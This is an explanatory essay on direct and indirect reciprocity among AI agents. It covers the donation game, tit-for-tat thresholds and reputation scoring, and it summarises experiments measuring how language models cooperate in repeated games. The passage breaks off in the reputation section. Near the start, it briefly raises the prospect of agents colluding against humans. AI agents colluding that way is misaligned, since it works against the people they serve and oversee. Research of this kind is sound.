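# Trust and cooperation among AI agents under direct and indirect reciprocity

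## Reciprocity, trust and the ways AI agents are connected

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, often with tools, a memory and messages to other agents. Companies and individuals now run many such agents, and one agent's work often depends on another's. How well they work together depends partly on whether each agent makes an effort on tasks that mostly benefit the others, and partly on how far it can rely on what the others give it. Biologists and economists have studied the same problem in animals and people for more than fifty years, under the name of reciprocity. In the last few years, researchers have started to run the games from that research with language models.

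Suppose two coding agents share a codebase and take turns reviewing each other's changes every day. When agent A reviews B's change, it can skim and approve it, or it can run the tests and check unusual cases, which uses computation A could have used for its own tasks. Both agents keep notes, so if A skims B's change and misses a bug, B can find out and skim A's next change in return.

In a pipeline of AI agents, each stage receives the previous stage's output and passes on its own. For example, in a four-stage pipeline, a search agent collects twenty documents, a researcher agent summarises them, a writer agent turns the summary into a draft, and an editor agent corrects the draft. The summary reaches the writer as plain text with no name on it. The writer cannot tell which agent made it, or whether that agent read all twenty documents or only three. It also has no way to send anything back,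 so it cannot respond differently to a careful researcher than to a careless one.

In both systems an agent can cooperate, which means giving something up so that another agent gains more than the first one loses. For example, an hour of careful review may save the other agent a day of debugging. Both systems also require trust, which means relying on another agent's action or output when it could turn out badly and nobody has fully checked it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, define cooperation somewhat more broadly, as acting for mutual benefit despite opportunities to gain at others' expense. They add that cooperation is not always welcome, since agents could collude against humans. The narrower definition suits games because it makes cooperation easier to count.

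### The donation game

In the donation game, one agent, the donor, can give another agent, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is greater than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the example of John and Bill, who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood has a cost c for the donor, and receiving it has a benefit b for the recipient.

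If both players choose at once whether to give, there are four possible outcomes, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* sets out in general form. Two helpers get b − c each. Two who withhold get 0 each. If only one helps, the helper ends up with −c and the other with b. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these (agent A's first, then agent B's):

| | B helps | B withholds |
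|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by helping. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −1 by helping. Either way, A gets 1 more by withholding, because it avoids the cost c of helping. The same holds for B. So two agents that each consider only their own payoff both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had helped.

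A situation like this, in which each party does better by withholding help but all do better if everyone helps, is a social dilemma. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. It covers any two-player game in which the payoffs rank as they do here, from highest to lowest: exploiting a helper, mutual help, mutual withholding, and helping an exploiter. *Heterogeneous Aspirations Promote Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* treats it as the minimal example of a social dilemma. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which withholding saves a player the same amount whatever the partner does.

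Experimenters often let only one side choose in a given round and then swap the roles. The dilemma remains, because a donor that gives loses 1 and a donor that withholds loses nothing. The ratio c/b, here one third, determines how likely a return must be for helping to benefit the donor.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

A single round alone gives a self-interested agent no reason to help. The agent has a reason when helping now affects the help it receives later, and the forms of reciprocity differ in how they link the two.

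Direct reciprocity is the simplest kind. I help you because you helped me. Agent A reviews B's change carefully today because B reviewed A's carefully yesterday. The prisoner's dilemma had been in use for some time before biologists took it up. *Game theory in biology* mentions a 1965 book by Rapoport and Chammah that analyses pairs of university students playing many rounds of the game. Robert Trivers gave the biological argument in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), with a model of how natural selection can work against cheaters who take help and do not return it. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses between species, to the warning cries of birds and to people.

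Indirect reciprocity is help that a third party returns or receives. The biologist Richard Alexander contrasted it with direct reciprocity in 1979 and developed the distinction in a 1987 book on moral systems. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, quotes his definitions, in which direct reciprocity is a return from the person who received the help and indirect reciprocity is a return from somebody else or from society at large. Alexander gave two examples of indirect reciprocity. In the first, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. In the second, C sees A help B and later helps A. These mechanisms are quite different, and later authors separated them. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity*, divide indirect reciprocity into upstream and downstream types.

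In downstream indirect reciprocity, which is based on reputation, I help you because I know that you have helped others. For example, an agent might lend spare computing time to a stranger whose record shows many such loans. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled this by giving each player a public score that rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Donors look at the recipient's score before they decide whether to help, so the same two players don't need to meet again.

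In upstream, or pay-it-forward, reciprocity, an agent helps the next agent because someone helped it. For example, an agent that inherits well-documented data documents its own output for whoever comes after. Sigmund gives the example of someone who has just had a door held open and holds it for the next person. He notes that this form appears in economic experiments and seems harder to explain theoretically. This is because a donor with a reputation to keep has something to lose by refusing, whereas an agent that has already been helped could keep the benefit without helping anyone else.

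All of these definitions require an agent to help because of what its partner has done or what it stands to receive. An agent that would have helped regardless is cooperating but not reciprocating. The two look the same in any single exchange, so an experimenter has to change the history, or the prospect of a return, and see whether the help changes too. This matters a good deal with language models, because their developers already train them to be helpful.

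### What the design of a system allows

The people who build the system largely determine which of these forms can arise, mostly through four features of its design.

Direct reciprocity depends on partners meeting again, so experimenters who want to study reputation on its own prevent repeat meetings. Vallinder and Hughes, and Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, arranged their pairings so that no agent faced the same partner twice.

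Repeated meetings support reciprocity only if the partners recognise each other. People can usually do this without help, but AI agents cannot. A thousand agents may run on the same model and write in the same style, and an agent without lasting memory begins each session not knowing whom it dealt with in the last one. Sigmund reports a remark by a colleague, Haigh: "For direct reciprocity, you need a face; for indirect reciprocity, you need a name." For AI agents, the system has to supply both, by giving each agent an identifier that stays the same and a memory in which it can look up the identifiers of others.

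Settings also differ in whether anyone records agents' conduct and who can see the record. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three cases. Under private monitoring, only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did. Under gossip, meaning messages between agents about how a third agent behaved, the recipient broadcasts a report that may or may not be true. Under perfect public monitoring, every agent sees every action. Reputation-based reciprocity needs some form of gossip or public monitoring. A log that only the human operator reads is not enough, since it cannot affect what the other agents do.

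The last fact is whether the beneficiary can repay, which requires something useful to the helper and a way to deliver it. The two code reviewers can repay each other. The writer agent in the pipeline has nothing useful to give the researcher and no way to deliver it, so it would still be unable to repay if it knew who wrote the summary and worked with the same researcher every day.

The table sorts five common arrangements by these facts. In a chain, each agent gives only to the next. A loop is a chain in which the last agent also gives to the first.

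| Arrangement | Do partners meet again? | Do they recognise each other? | Is there a record of conduct? | Can the beneficiary repay? | Form of reciprocity possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral exchange | Yes | Yes | In each partner's memory | Yes | Direct |
| Marketplace | Seldom | By account name, if names last | Yes, with ratings or gossip | Seldom, but others can reward the helper | Reputation-based |
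| Chain | No | No | No | No | Pay-it-forward |
| Loop | Only if it goes round again | Neighbours at most | No | Not directly, only through the others | Pay-it-forward, with a possible return to the first giver |
| Pipeline | Perhaps, but often without memory | Often not | Often in logs the agents cannot see | No | Pay-it-forward, unless the design adds a visible record or a way back |

These entries are defaults, and a designer can change most of them. Two agents in a marketplace that trade with each other every week form a bilateral exchange. Reputation becomes possible in the pipeline if its operator puts the researcher's name and track record at the top of each summary and lets later stages choose whose summaries to use.

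The loop adds one link to a chain, which makes a great difference to a self-interested agent because help can now return to the agent that gave it. However, Sigmund reports that Boyd and Richerson analysed such loops in 1989 and found them fragile, because help returns by such a roundabout route that the cycle breaks easily.

Reciprocity matters in a marketplace when help comes first and the return comes later or from another agent, or when the buyer cannot judge the quality of the work at the time of sale. Some marketplace exchanges don't need it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. They bargain through a third agent, and one assistant pays the other to give way. If the payment arrives at the same moment as the concession, neither assistant needs to remember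 past dealings or protect its reputation.

### Unwilling or unable

Cooperation concerns the agent that gives, trust concerns the agent that receives, and either can occur without the other. The researcher cooperates without being trusted if it reads all twenty documents carefully but a suspicious writer looks everything up again. There is trust without cooperation if the writer bases the whole draft on the researcher's work when the researcher only skimmed three documents.

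Competence is separate from both. If the summary contains a false figure, the researcher may have skipped the document with the right one to save effort. It may also have read every page and still produced a wrong number. Tomašev and colleagues list hallucination, the production of false statements as if they were fact, among the known flaws of current agents. The output is the same whether the agent was unwilling or unable to get the figure right.

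*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) discusses models in which players sometimes fail to help even though their strategy calls for it, either because they make an error in carrying it out or because they lack resources. Nowak and Sigmund find it plausible that donors lack resources just when recipients need help. An AI agent is in the same position when it runs out of room in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or when its search tool stops responding. Its partner sees only that no help came, so a partner that reciprocates strictly will punish the agent as though it had chosen not to help.

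If the researcher's figures are often wrong, the writer should stop relying on it, and the reason hardly matters. Withholding its own help in return makes sense only if the researcher is unwilling to do better, since no penalty will make an agent able to do what it cannot do. The operator's remedy also depends on the cause. Repeated dealings, reputations and rewards can make an agent more willing, while inability calls for a better model, better tools, or ways of checking the output.

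One way to test whether the researcher is holding back or is unable to do better is to keep the task fixed and change the incentives. If its summaries improve once it learns that the writer will be doing work for it tomorrow, it had been holding back. If the same errors persist, inability is the more likely explanation, but some agents may not respond to incentives at all.

The donation game mostly avoids the difficulty of telling unwillingness from inability. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, the donor names an amount to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Nearly any model can name an amount, so a refusal mostly reflects unwillingness, unless the agent misread the rules. The game therefore leaves out the doubt about ability that makes a real handover hard to judge.

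### When agents have separate interests

The payoff table assumes that A's and B's payoffs are separate. This is plainly true when different people or organisations run the agents, as with the two holiday assistants, which cannot both get the room.

Under a single operator this is much less obvious. Suppose both code reviewers act only on the quality of the finished product, so each in effect counts the sum of the two payoffs as its own. Helping then raises that sum by b − c = 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the partner does, so helping is always better and there is no dilemma. A poor handover in such a system comes from lack of skill or misunderstanding, not from a conflict of interest that reciprocity could fix.

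An agent may also give its partner's payoff partial weight. Let s be that weight, where 0 means the agent ignores its partner and 1 means it counts the partner's payoff as fully as its own. Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, which the agent values at s × b. The agent therefore helps, even if it expects nothing in return, when s is greater than c/b, which is one third with the numbers in the table. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which Nowak and Sigmund cite in their 1998 work, with the relatedness of two animals in place of s.

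Instructions can give agents separate interests even when one operator runs them all, and in the experiments they nearly always do. Vallinder and Hughes, whose agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, told each agent that its goal was to finish with as many units as possible. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a self-interested objective, such as maximising their own long-term utility. The researchers therefore wrote the dilemma into the prompt. This is a fair way to study agents that serve rival users, but it provides weaker evidence about agents whose operator has told them to work together.

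Selection can have a similar effect without any instruction to be selfish. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the six richest of twelve agents survive into the next generation and new agents replace the rest. They compare this to users or providers replacing agents that do less well than their peers. An operator who ranks its coding agents by tickets closed and drops the bottom half creates much the same contest, and carefully reviewing a colleague's code then counts against the reviewer. A similar problem arises in the pipeline if the operator tells the researcher agent to keep its own computing costs down. The researcher then has a reason to read three documents, even if the operator, who also pays for the writer's and the editor's time, would have wanted it to read twenty.

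## Direct reciprocity between agents that meet again

The two code reviewers share a project, so if agent A reviews carelessly today, agent B may do the same to A tomorrow. Whether that loss outweighs the computation A saves by skimming depends on how likely they are to work together again. The donation game gives an exact threshold for that probability.

### How likely the next meeting has to be

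The calculation uses tit-for-tat, a strategy in which an agent helps in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. According to *Game theory in biology*, Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 book mentions it briefly. The strategy became famous when it won a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited researchers to submit strategies. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes tit-for-tat as cooperative, retaliating and forgiving.

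Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. The first round always happens, the second happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w).

Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time, so each earns b − c per round and (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A player that always withholds gets b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the partner copies its refusal. Its total is b. Cooperating is at least as good if

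(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb. Taking b from both sides leaves −c ≥ −wb, which is the same as

w ≥ c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation holds if w is at least one third.

| w | Expected rounds | Total for each of two tit-for-tat players | Total for a permanent defector against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
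| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

A defector might instead withhold help once and then resume cooperating. It gains c in the round when it withholds. In the next round, if there is one, it helps while its partner retaliates, so it misses a benefit of b. Withholding once is therefore better than continuing to help only if c is greater than wb, which is the same threshold as before.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths* gives general formulas for the total payoffs in other versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a helper, R for mutual help and P for mutual withholding. Mutual cooperation earns R/(1 − w) and permanent defection earns T + wP/(1 − w), so cooperation holds if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Many experiments use T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which makes the threshold one half.

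Cooperation can last when this condition holds, but it may not start. Two agents that always withhold are also in a stable position, whatever w is. If one of them switches to tit-for-tat, it loses c in the first round and gets nothing back.

### A known last round

So far neither player has known which round would be the last. Suppose instead that both reviewers know the project ends after ten reviews each. In the tenth round, a careful review can't bring any later help, so both agents skim. Both can predict this, so they have no reason to review carefully in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts that the agents never cooperate, although ten rounds of mutual help would have earned each of them 20.

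People don't play this way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites experiments in which 10 to 20 per cent of people still cooperate in the final round. Affonso also cites a 1982 explanation from Kreps and colleagues, that a player who thinks its partner might be the kind that returns help can do better by cooperating until near the end and then defecting.

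In the main experiments below, the models are told how many rounds they will play, and none of these experiments varies w. They can show whether a model responds to its partner and whether it defects at the end, but they don't test the threshold.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Suppose B's test runner crashes and B approves a change it never checked. If both agents play tit-for-tat, A retaliates in the next round, while B helps because A's last review was careful. They then swap roles every round until another mistake breaks the pattern. Each agent alternates between payoffs of 3 and −1, averaging 1 per round instead of the 2 it got before. A strategy called grim trigger does even worse, because it never helps again after a single refusal.

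Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes helping after a refusal. Let g be the probability that it does so. If g is too high, the partner can withhold and still get plenty of help. When A helps such a partner today, the chance that the partner helps tomorrow rises from g to 1, an increase of 1 − g. That is worth b to A if there is a tomorrow, so helping pays as long as

w(1 − g)b ≥ c

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the strategy can forgive up to 63% of refusals (g = 0.63) and a self-interested partner will still do best by helping every time.

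Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, divide most classical strategies into "partners", which are generous and reach mutual cooperation, and "rivals", which never let the other player earn a higher payoff. Partners do well in large populations, while rivals do well in one-on-one play. They searched exhaustively for strategies that are both and highlighted one called CAPRI (cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise). A CAPRI player accepts punishment after its own mistake, and it punishes its partner's mistake before returning to cooperation. A team of coding agents could follow the same rule fairly easily, provided each agent can tell from the record who made the first mistake.

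### The first experiments with language models

An early result from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) still shapes how people think about language models in these games, though it is now dated. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games against one another and against simple programmed opponents. The prompt described the payoffs in words, labelled the options F and J to avoid loaded terms, and listed the results of earlier rounds.

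One programmed opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 behaved the same way when Akata and colleagues relabelled the options or changed the payoffs from points to dollars or coins. When they told it in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. But it began cooperating again in round 3 when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

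As Akata and colleagues acknowledge, defecting throughout earns the most against an opponent that will cooperate regardless, and backward induction also leads to defection in a game of known length. GPT-4's defection is therefore not necessarily vindictive. The prompt about mistakes is more informative, since one sentence changed how GPT-4 responded to the same history.

Other models of that period seemed more cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first, even against opponents that chose at random and seldom cooperated.

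By 2026, the differences between models had become the main finding. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined strategies that models wrote for the game with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Cooperative and neutral strategies from Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with each other at least 99 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-5.4 Mini did so at least 88 per cent of the time. The aggressive strategies varied far more between models. Against another aggressive strategy, Claude 4.6's never cooperated, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated 0.6 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated 41 per cent of the time.

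### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso's study is much larger, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games, 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games ran for ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds, showed the full history, and labeled the options with neutral letters that changed from trial to trial. The models received no system prompt, so nobody told them to be selfish or kind.

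Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect, with five trials for each combination. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination.

Ten of the games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the rest include games in which several players contribute to a common pot. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

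The models differed much less on games that test skill. They coordinated successfully at rates from 0.62 to 0.85 and scored from 0.54 to 0.90 on strategic reasoning. This suggests that models such as GPT-5 Nano mostly choose not to cooperate, rather than being unable to follow the game.

Affonso used a reciprocity index to measure how each model responds to its partner. The index is how often the model cooperates right after its partner cooperated, minus how often it cooperates right after its partner defected. Perfect tit-for-tat scores 100, and an agent that ignores its partner's behaviour should score about 0.

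| Model | Overall cooperation (%) | After partner cooperated (%) | After partner defected (%) | Reciprocity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 60.0 |
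| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |

LLaMA 3.3 70B is the odd one out, since it cooperated more often with partners that had just defected.

In the donation game, helping a partner in one round raises the chance that it helps in the next by the index, written as a fraction. Helping is therefore worthwhile if w × index × b is at least c. If the rates in the table carried over to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a self-interested agent should cooperate with Claude Opus 4.6 when w is at least 0.38, and with GPT-4o Mini when w is at least 0.68. With GPT-5 Mini, no value of w would be high enough to justify cooperating, because its behaviour hardly depends on what its partner does.

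Only Anthropic's models stand apart from other developers', with cooperation rates of 39 to 72 per cent. OpenAI's range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8. These wide ranges call for caution about Affonso's conclusion that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. Affonso also finds that Anthropic's frontier models cooperate about 30 points more than its cheaper Haiku models. Part of that gap may come from the opponents. In the rounds used to calculate the index, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had just cooperated 72 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 50 per cent, though some of those partners were responding to the model's own behaviour. The two rates used to calculate the index partly correct for this, and Haiku still scores lower.

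Changes between generations are easier to see among models of similar size. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3 (GPT-5 Mini). Its larger models fell from 53.7 (GPT-4.1) to 23.0 (GPT-5.3), then rose to 48.4 (GPT-5.4). Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 28.5 and then 56.8, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7, was well below Gemini 3 Pro. I would not extrapolate these trends to the next model.

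### What a high index means

A high index is good evidence that a model isn't simply helping everyone, because a model that helped regardless of how others behaved would score about 0, as would one that never helped. No model in the study came close to helping everyone. The highest rate of cooperation after a defection was 24.1 per cent, for Ministral 14B. This is a little surprising, given how hard developers work to make their models helpful.

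A model may cooperate in a repeated game without thinking about future returns. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, the final round. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Both behaved as if they cooperated for the sake of later rounds, much as Kreps and colleagues described. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6 per cent of the time in round 9 and 56.9 per cent in round 10, when no return was possible. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not be applying backward induction here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits neither group well, since it fell from 60.9 per cent to 32.2 per cent.

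The index also doesn't separate a forgiving agent from one that holds a grudge. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect right after a defection. They differ only once the partner starts cooperating again, when tit-for-tat cooperates too and grim trigger keeps defecting. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they cooperated after fewer than 3 per cent of defections. GPT-4.1, at 1.5 per cent, meets the same criterion, yet the study lists it as a strict reciprocator. An opponent that defects only once, like the one Akata and colleagues used, would be a better test.

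An agent can even get a high index without reacting to its partner at all. For example, an agent might flip a coin before each game to decide whether to cooperate in all ten rounds or defect in all ten. Its partner plays tit-for-tat, so the partner copies the agent's previous move. If half the games go each way, the agent cooperates after 90 per cent of its partner's cooperative moves and none of its partner's defections. This gives it an index of 90, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's.

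The frontier Claude models almost certainly reciprocate. They cooperated in every round with an opponent that always cooperates and far less with one that always defects, and neither opponent reacts to the model's moves. It is harder to tell whether models that mostly played other models also reciprocate, because their opponents may have been reacting to them.

### The same game with larger numbers

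Multiplying both b and c by 1,000 changes neither c/b nor the threshold for w. Backward induction also gives the same result. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models also play the same way when payoffs are scaled.

The researchers had agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma framed as a police interrogation. Each round carried a penalty of 0, 2, 6 or 10 for each agent, and the goal was to keep penalties as low as possible. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Each of the five models played only against itself, and there were 10,000 games in total.

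| Model | Lowest cooperation across the ten scales (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9 | 49.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 |

Every model changed its behaviour by more than chance would explain. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Because the models moved in different directions, the average over all five varied by only 15 points, compared with 64 for Grok.

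When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative, by 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. With larger penalties, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 points more when told it was cooperative, as one would expect. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told they were selfish at every penalty scale.

Prompt language also mattered, with English producing the largest swings for four of the five models. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the agent to maximise its reward, so the researchers do not attribute the differences to language alone. They don't know why scale matters. Small decimals may be unfamiliar to the models, or the interrogation story, which stays the same at every scale, may influence them more when the numbers are small.

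Han and colleagues also addressed the problem of the coin-flipping agent by separating the effect of the partner's last move from that of the agent's own last move. The agent's own move had the larger effect in all five models, though for Claude Haiku 4.5 the partner's move mattered almost as much. Four of the models cooperated more after their partner had cooperated, but Qwen3 cooperated less.

This makes me doubt that a single cooperation rate describes a model. An operator who wants to know how an agent will treat a repeat partner should test it with the stakes, instructions and language it will encounter in use.

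### Repeated play with rival teams

Some biologists and economists argue that repeated interaction alone doesn't explain human cooperation, and that it promotes cooperation much better when groups also compete. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this idea in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* with three small open models, Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b.

Tonini and Galke ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas among six agents running on the same model. The agents could end a match early and move on to the next opponent, and they revised a written plan every five rounds. In the first condition, every agent played every other and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The third kept the teams but had every agent play every other, including teammates, and each agent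 pursued both a high personal score and a high team score. Each condition ran five times per model.

The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves over all rounds, with first rounds in brackets.

| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22 (27) | 23 (26) | 32 (39) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21 (29) | 13 (29) | 43 (43) |
| Cogito 14b | 50 (61) | 59 (71) | 55 (65) |

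Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when the researchers combined repetition with team competition. Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone, but it also did worst on comprehension questions, so it may not have understood the game.

I don't think the increase for Qwen3 and Phi4 is mainly reciprocity. Tonini and Galke found that it came mostly from matches between teammates, which the second condition did not include. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn a total of 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An agent trying to raise its team's total should therefore cooperate with a teammate even if they will never meet again.

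The first-round results are more interesting because the prompt hid who the opponent was. But two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an agent had some reason to start by cooperating in case the opponent was a teammate. A fairer test would keep the goal and the opponents the same and change only whether the agents meet again.

### When the partner's memory or model changes

So far, each agent has had the same partner in round 2 as in round 1. With AI agents this isn't guaranteed. Suppose B's operator wipes B's memory every night, while A remembers everything. B keeps its name, its model and its habit of playing tit-for-tat. Does A still face the same agent?

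B starts each morning by helping, whatever A did the day before, so direct reciprocity gives A no selfish reason to cooperate, even though they are almost certain to meet again. If they review one change a day, A gets a payoff of 3 every day by skimming and only 2 by being careful. Claude Opus 4.6 would be open to this kind of exploitation, since it cooperated in the first round of every game in Affonso's study.

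If B's record is wiped only some of the time, let r be the chance that this happens before the next round. A's help affects B's next move only if there is a next round and B still remembers, so the condition becomes w(1 − r) ≥ c/b. With w = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, r can be as high as 0.63. The same limit applies to generous tit-for-tat, because a partner that forgets a refusal treats A the same way as one that forgives it.

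A written log solves the problem without any change to the model. If B reads an accurate record of A's reviews before each of its own, it can respond just as it would have from memory. A must not be able to edit the log.

Suppose the log survives but the operator replaces B's model and keeps the name. If B ran on GPT-4o Mini and now runs on GPT-5 Mini, Affonso's figures suggest that its rate of cooperation after a cooperative move by A would fall from 67.2 to 10.5 per cent. Until A noticed the change, it would keep reviewing carefully because of B's good record and get little in return. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would change much less, since their indices are 79.9 and 87.6.

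A may not hear about the replacement. Han and colleagues point out that a provider can redirect an undated model name to a different version, and two of the six names they used were undated. An operator can reduce the risk by choosing a dated version and telling B's partners about any change.

B's own incentives depend on whose interests it serves. If B cares only about its own score and knows that a new model will replace it tomorrow, today is its last round and it has no reason to review carefully. If B serves its operator's interests, it has as much reason to cooperate as before, because the operator will still need A's help tomorrow.

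I think A faces the same partner as long as A's conduct now affects how the agent under that name treats it later, in roughly the same way as before. This can still be true if a new model takes over the old log, but not if the old model loses its log, even if nothing else about it has changed.

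## How reputation can sustain cooperation among strangers

In a marketplace of AI agents, agent A may refuse to lend agent B spare computing time and never meet B again. A has a selfish reason to help only if other agents learn what it did and treat it better or worse as a result. Whether they do depends on how widely information about A's choice spreads and how they judge that choice.

### Image scoring

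Image scoring is the simplest way to judge a player's reputation. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a player's score is the number of times it has helped minus the number of times it has refused, so everyone starts at 0. Each player helps only recipients whose score is at least its own threshold, k. A player with a very low k helps everyone, and one with a very high k helps nobody. With k = 0, a player helps newcomers and anyone that has helped at least as often as it has refused.

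In one simulation, 100 players began with random values of k, had about 2.5 interactions each per generation, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. By generation 166, all of them had k = 0, so everyone helped. Conditions favoured cooperation, since recipients gained ten times what helpers lost and everyone knew every score.

A simpler version of the model shows how much agents need to know about each other. An agent has a good reputation if it helped the last time it was a donor, and a bad one if it refused. A donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. Discriminators are donors that refuse recipients they know have a bad reputation and help all others.

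Suppose A is the donor and everyone else is a discriminator. Refusing saves A the cost c but gives it a bad name, which lasts until A is next a donor. In each round A is equally likely to give or to receive, so the expected number of times it receives before it next gives is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. On that occasion a bad name costs A the benefit b if the donor knows about it, which has probability q. Helping is therefore better if qb > c, or

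q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, A does better by helping only if q, the chance that a donor knows A's record, is above one third. If half of all donors know it, A saves 1 by refusing but loses 1.5 on average in help from others. If only a quarter know it, A loses 0.75, so it does better by refusing. The condition resembles the one for direct reciprocity, with q in place of the chance of another round.

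This calculation assumes that the rounds go on indefinitely. If another round follows with probability w, A can expect to receive only w/(2 − w) times before it next gives, so q has to be higher. Nowak and Sigmund express this as a minimum for the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), which must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum rises steeply as q falls towards one third:

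| Chance that a donor knows the recipient's name (q) | Expected rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 11 |
| 1/3 or less | No number is enough |

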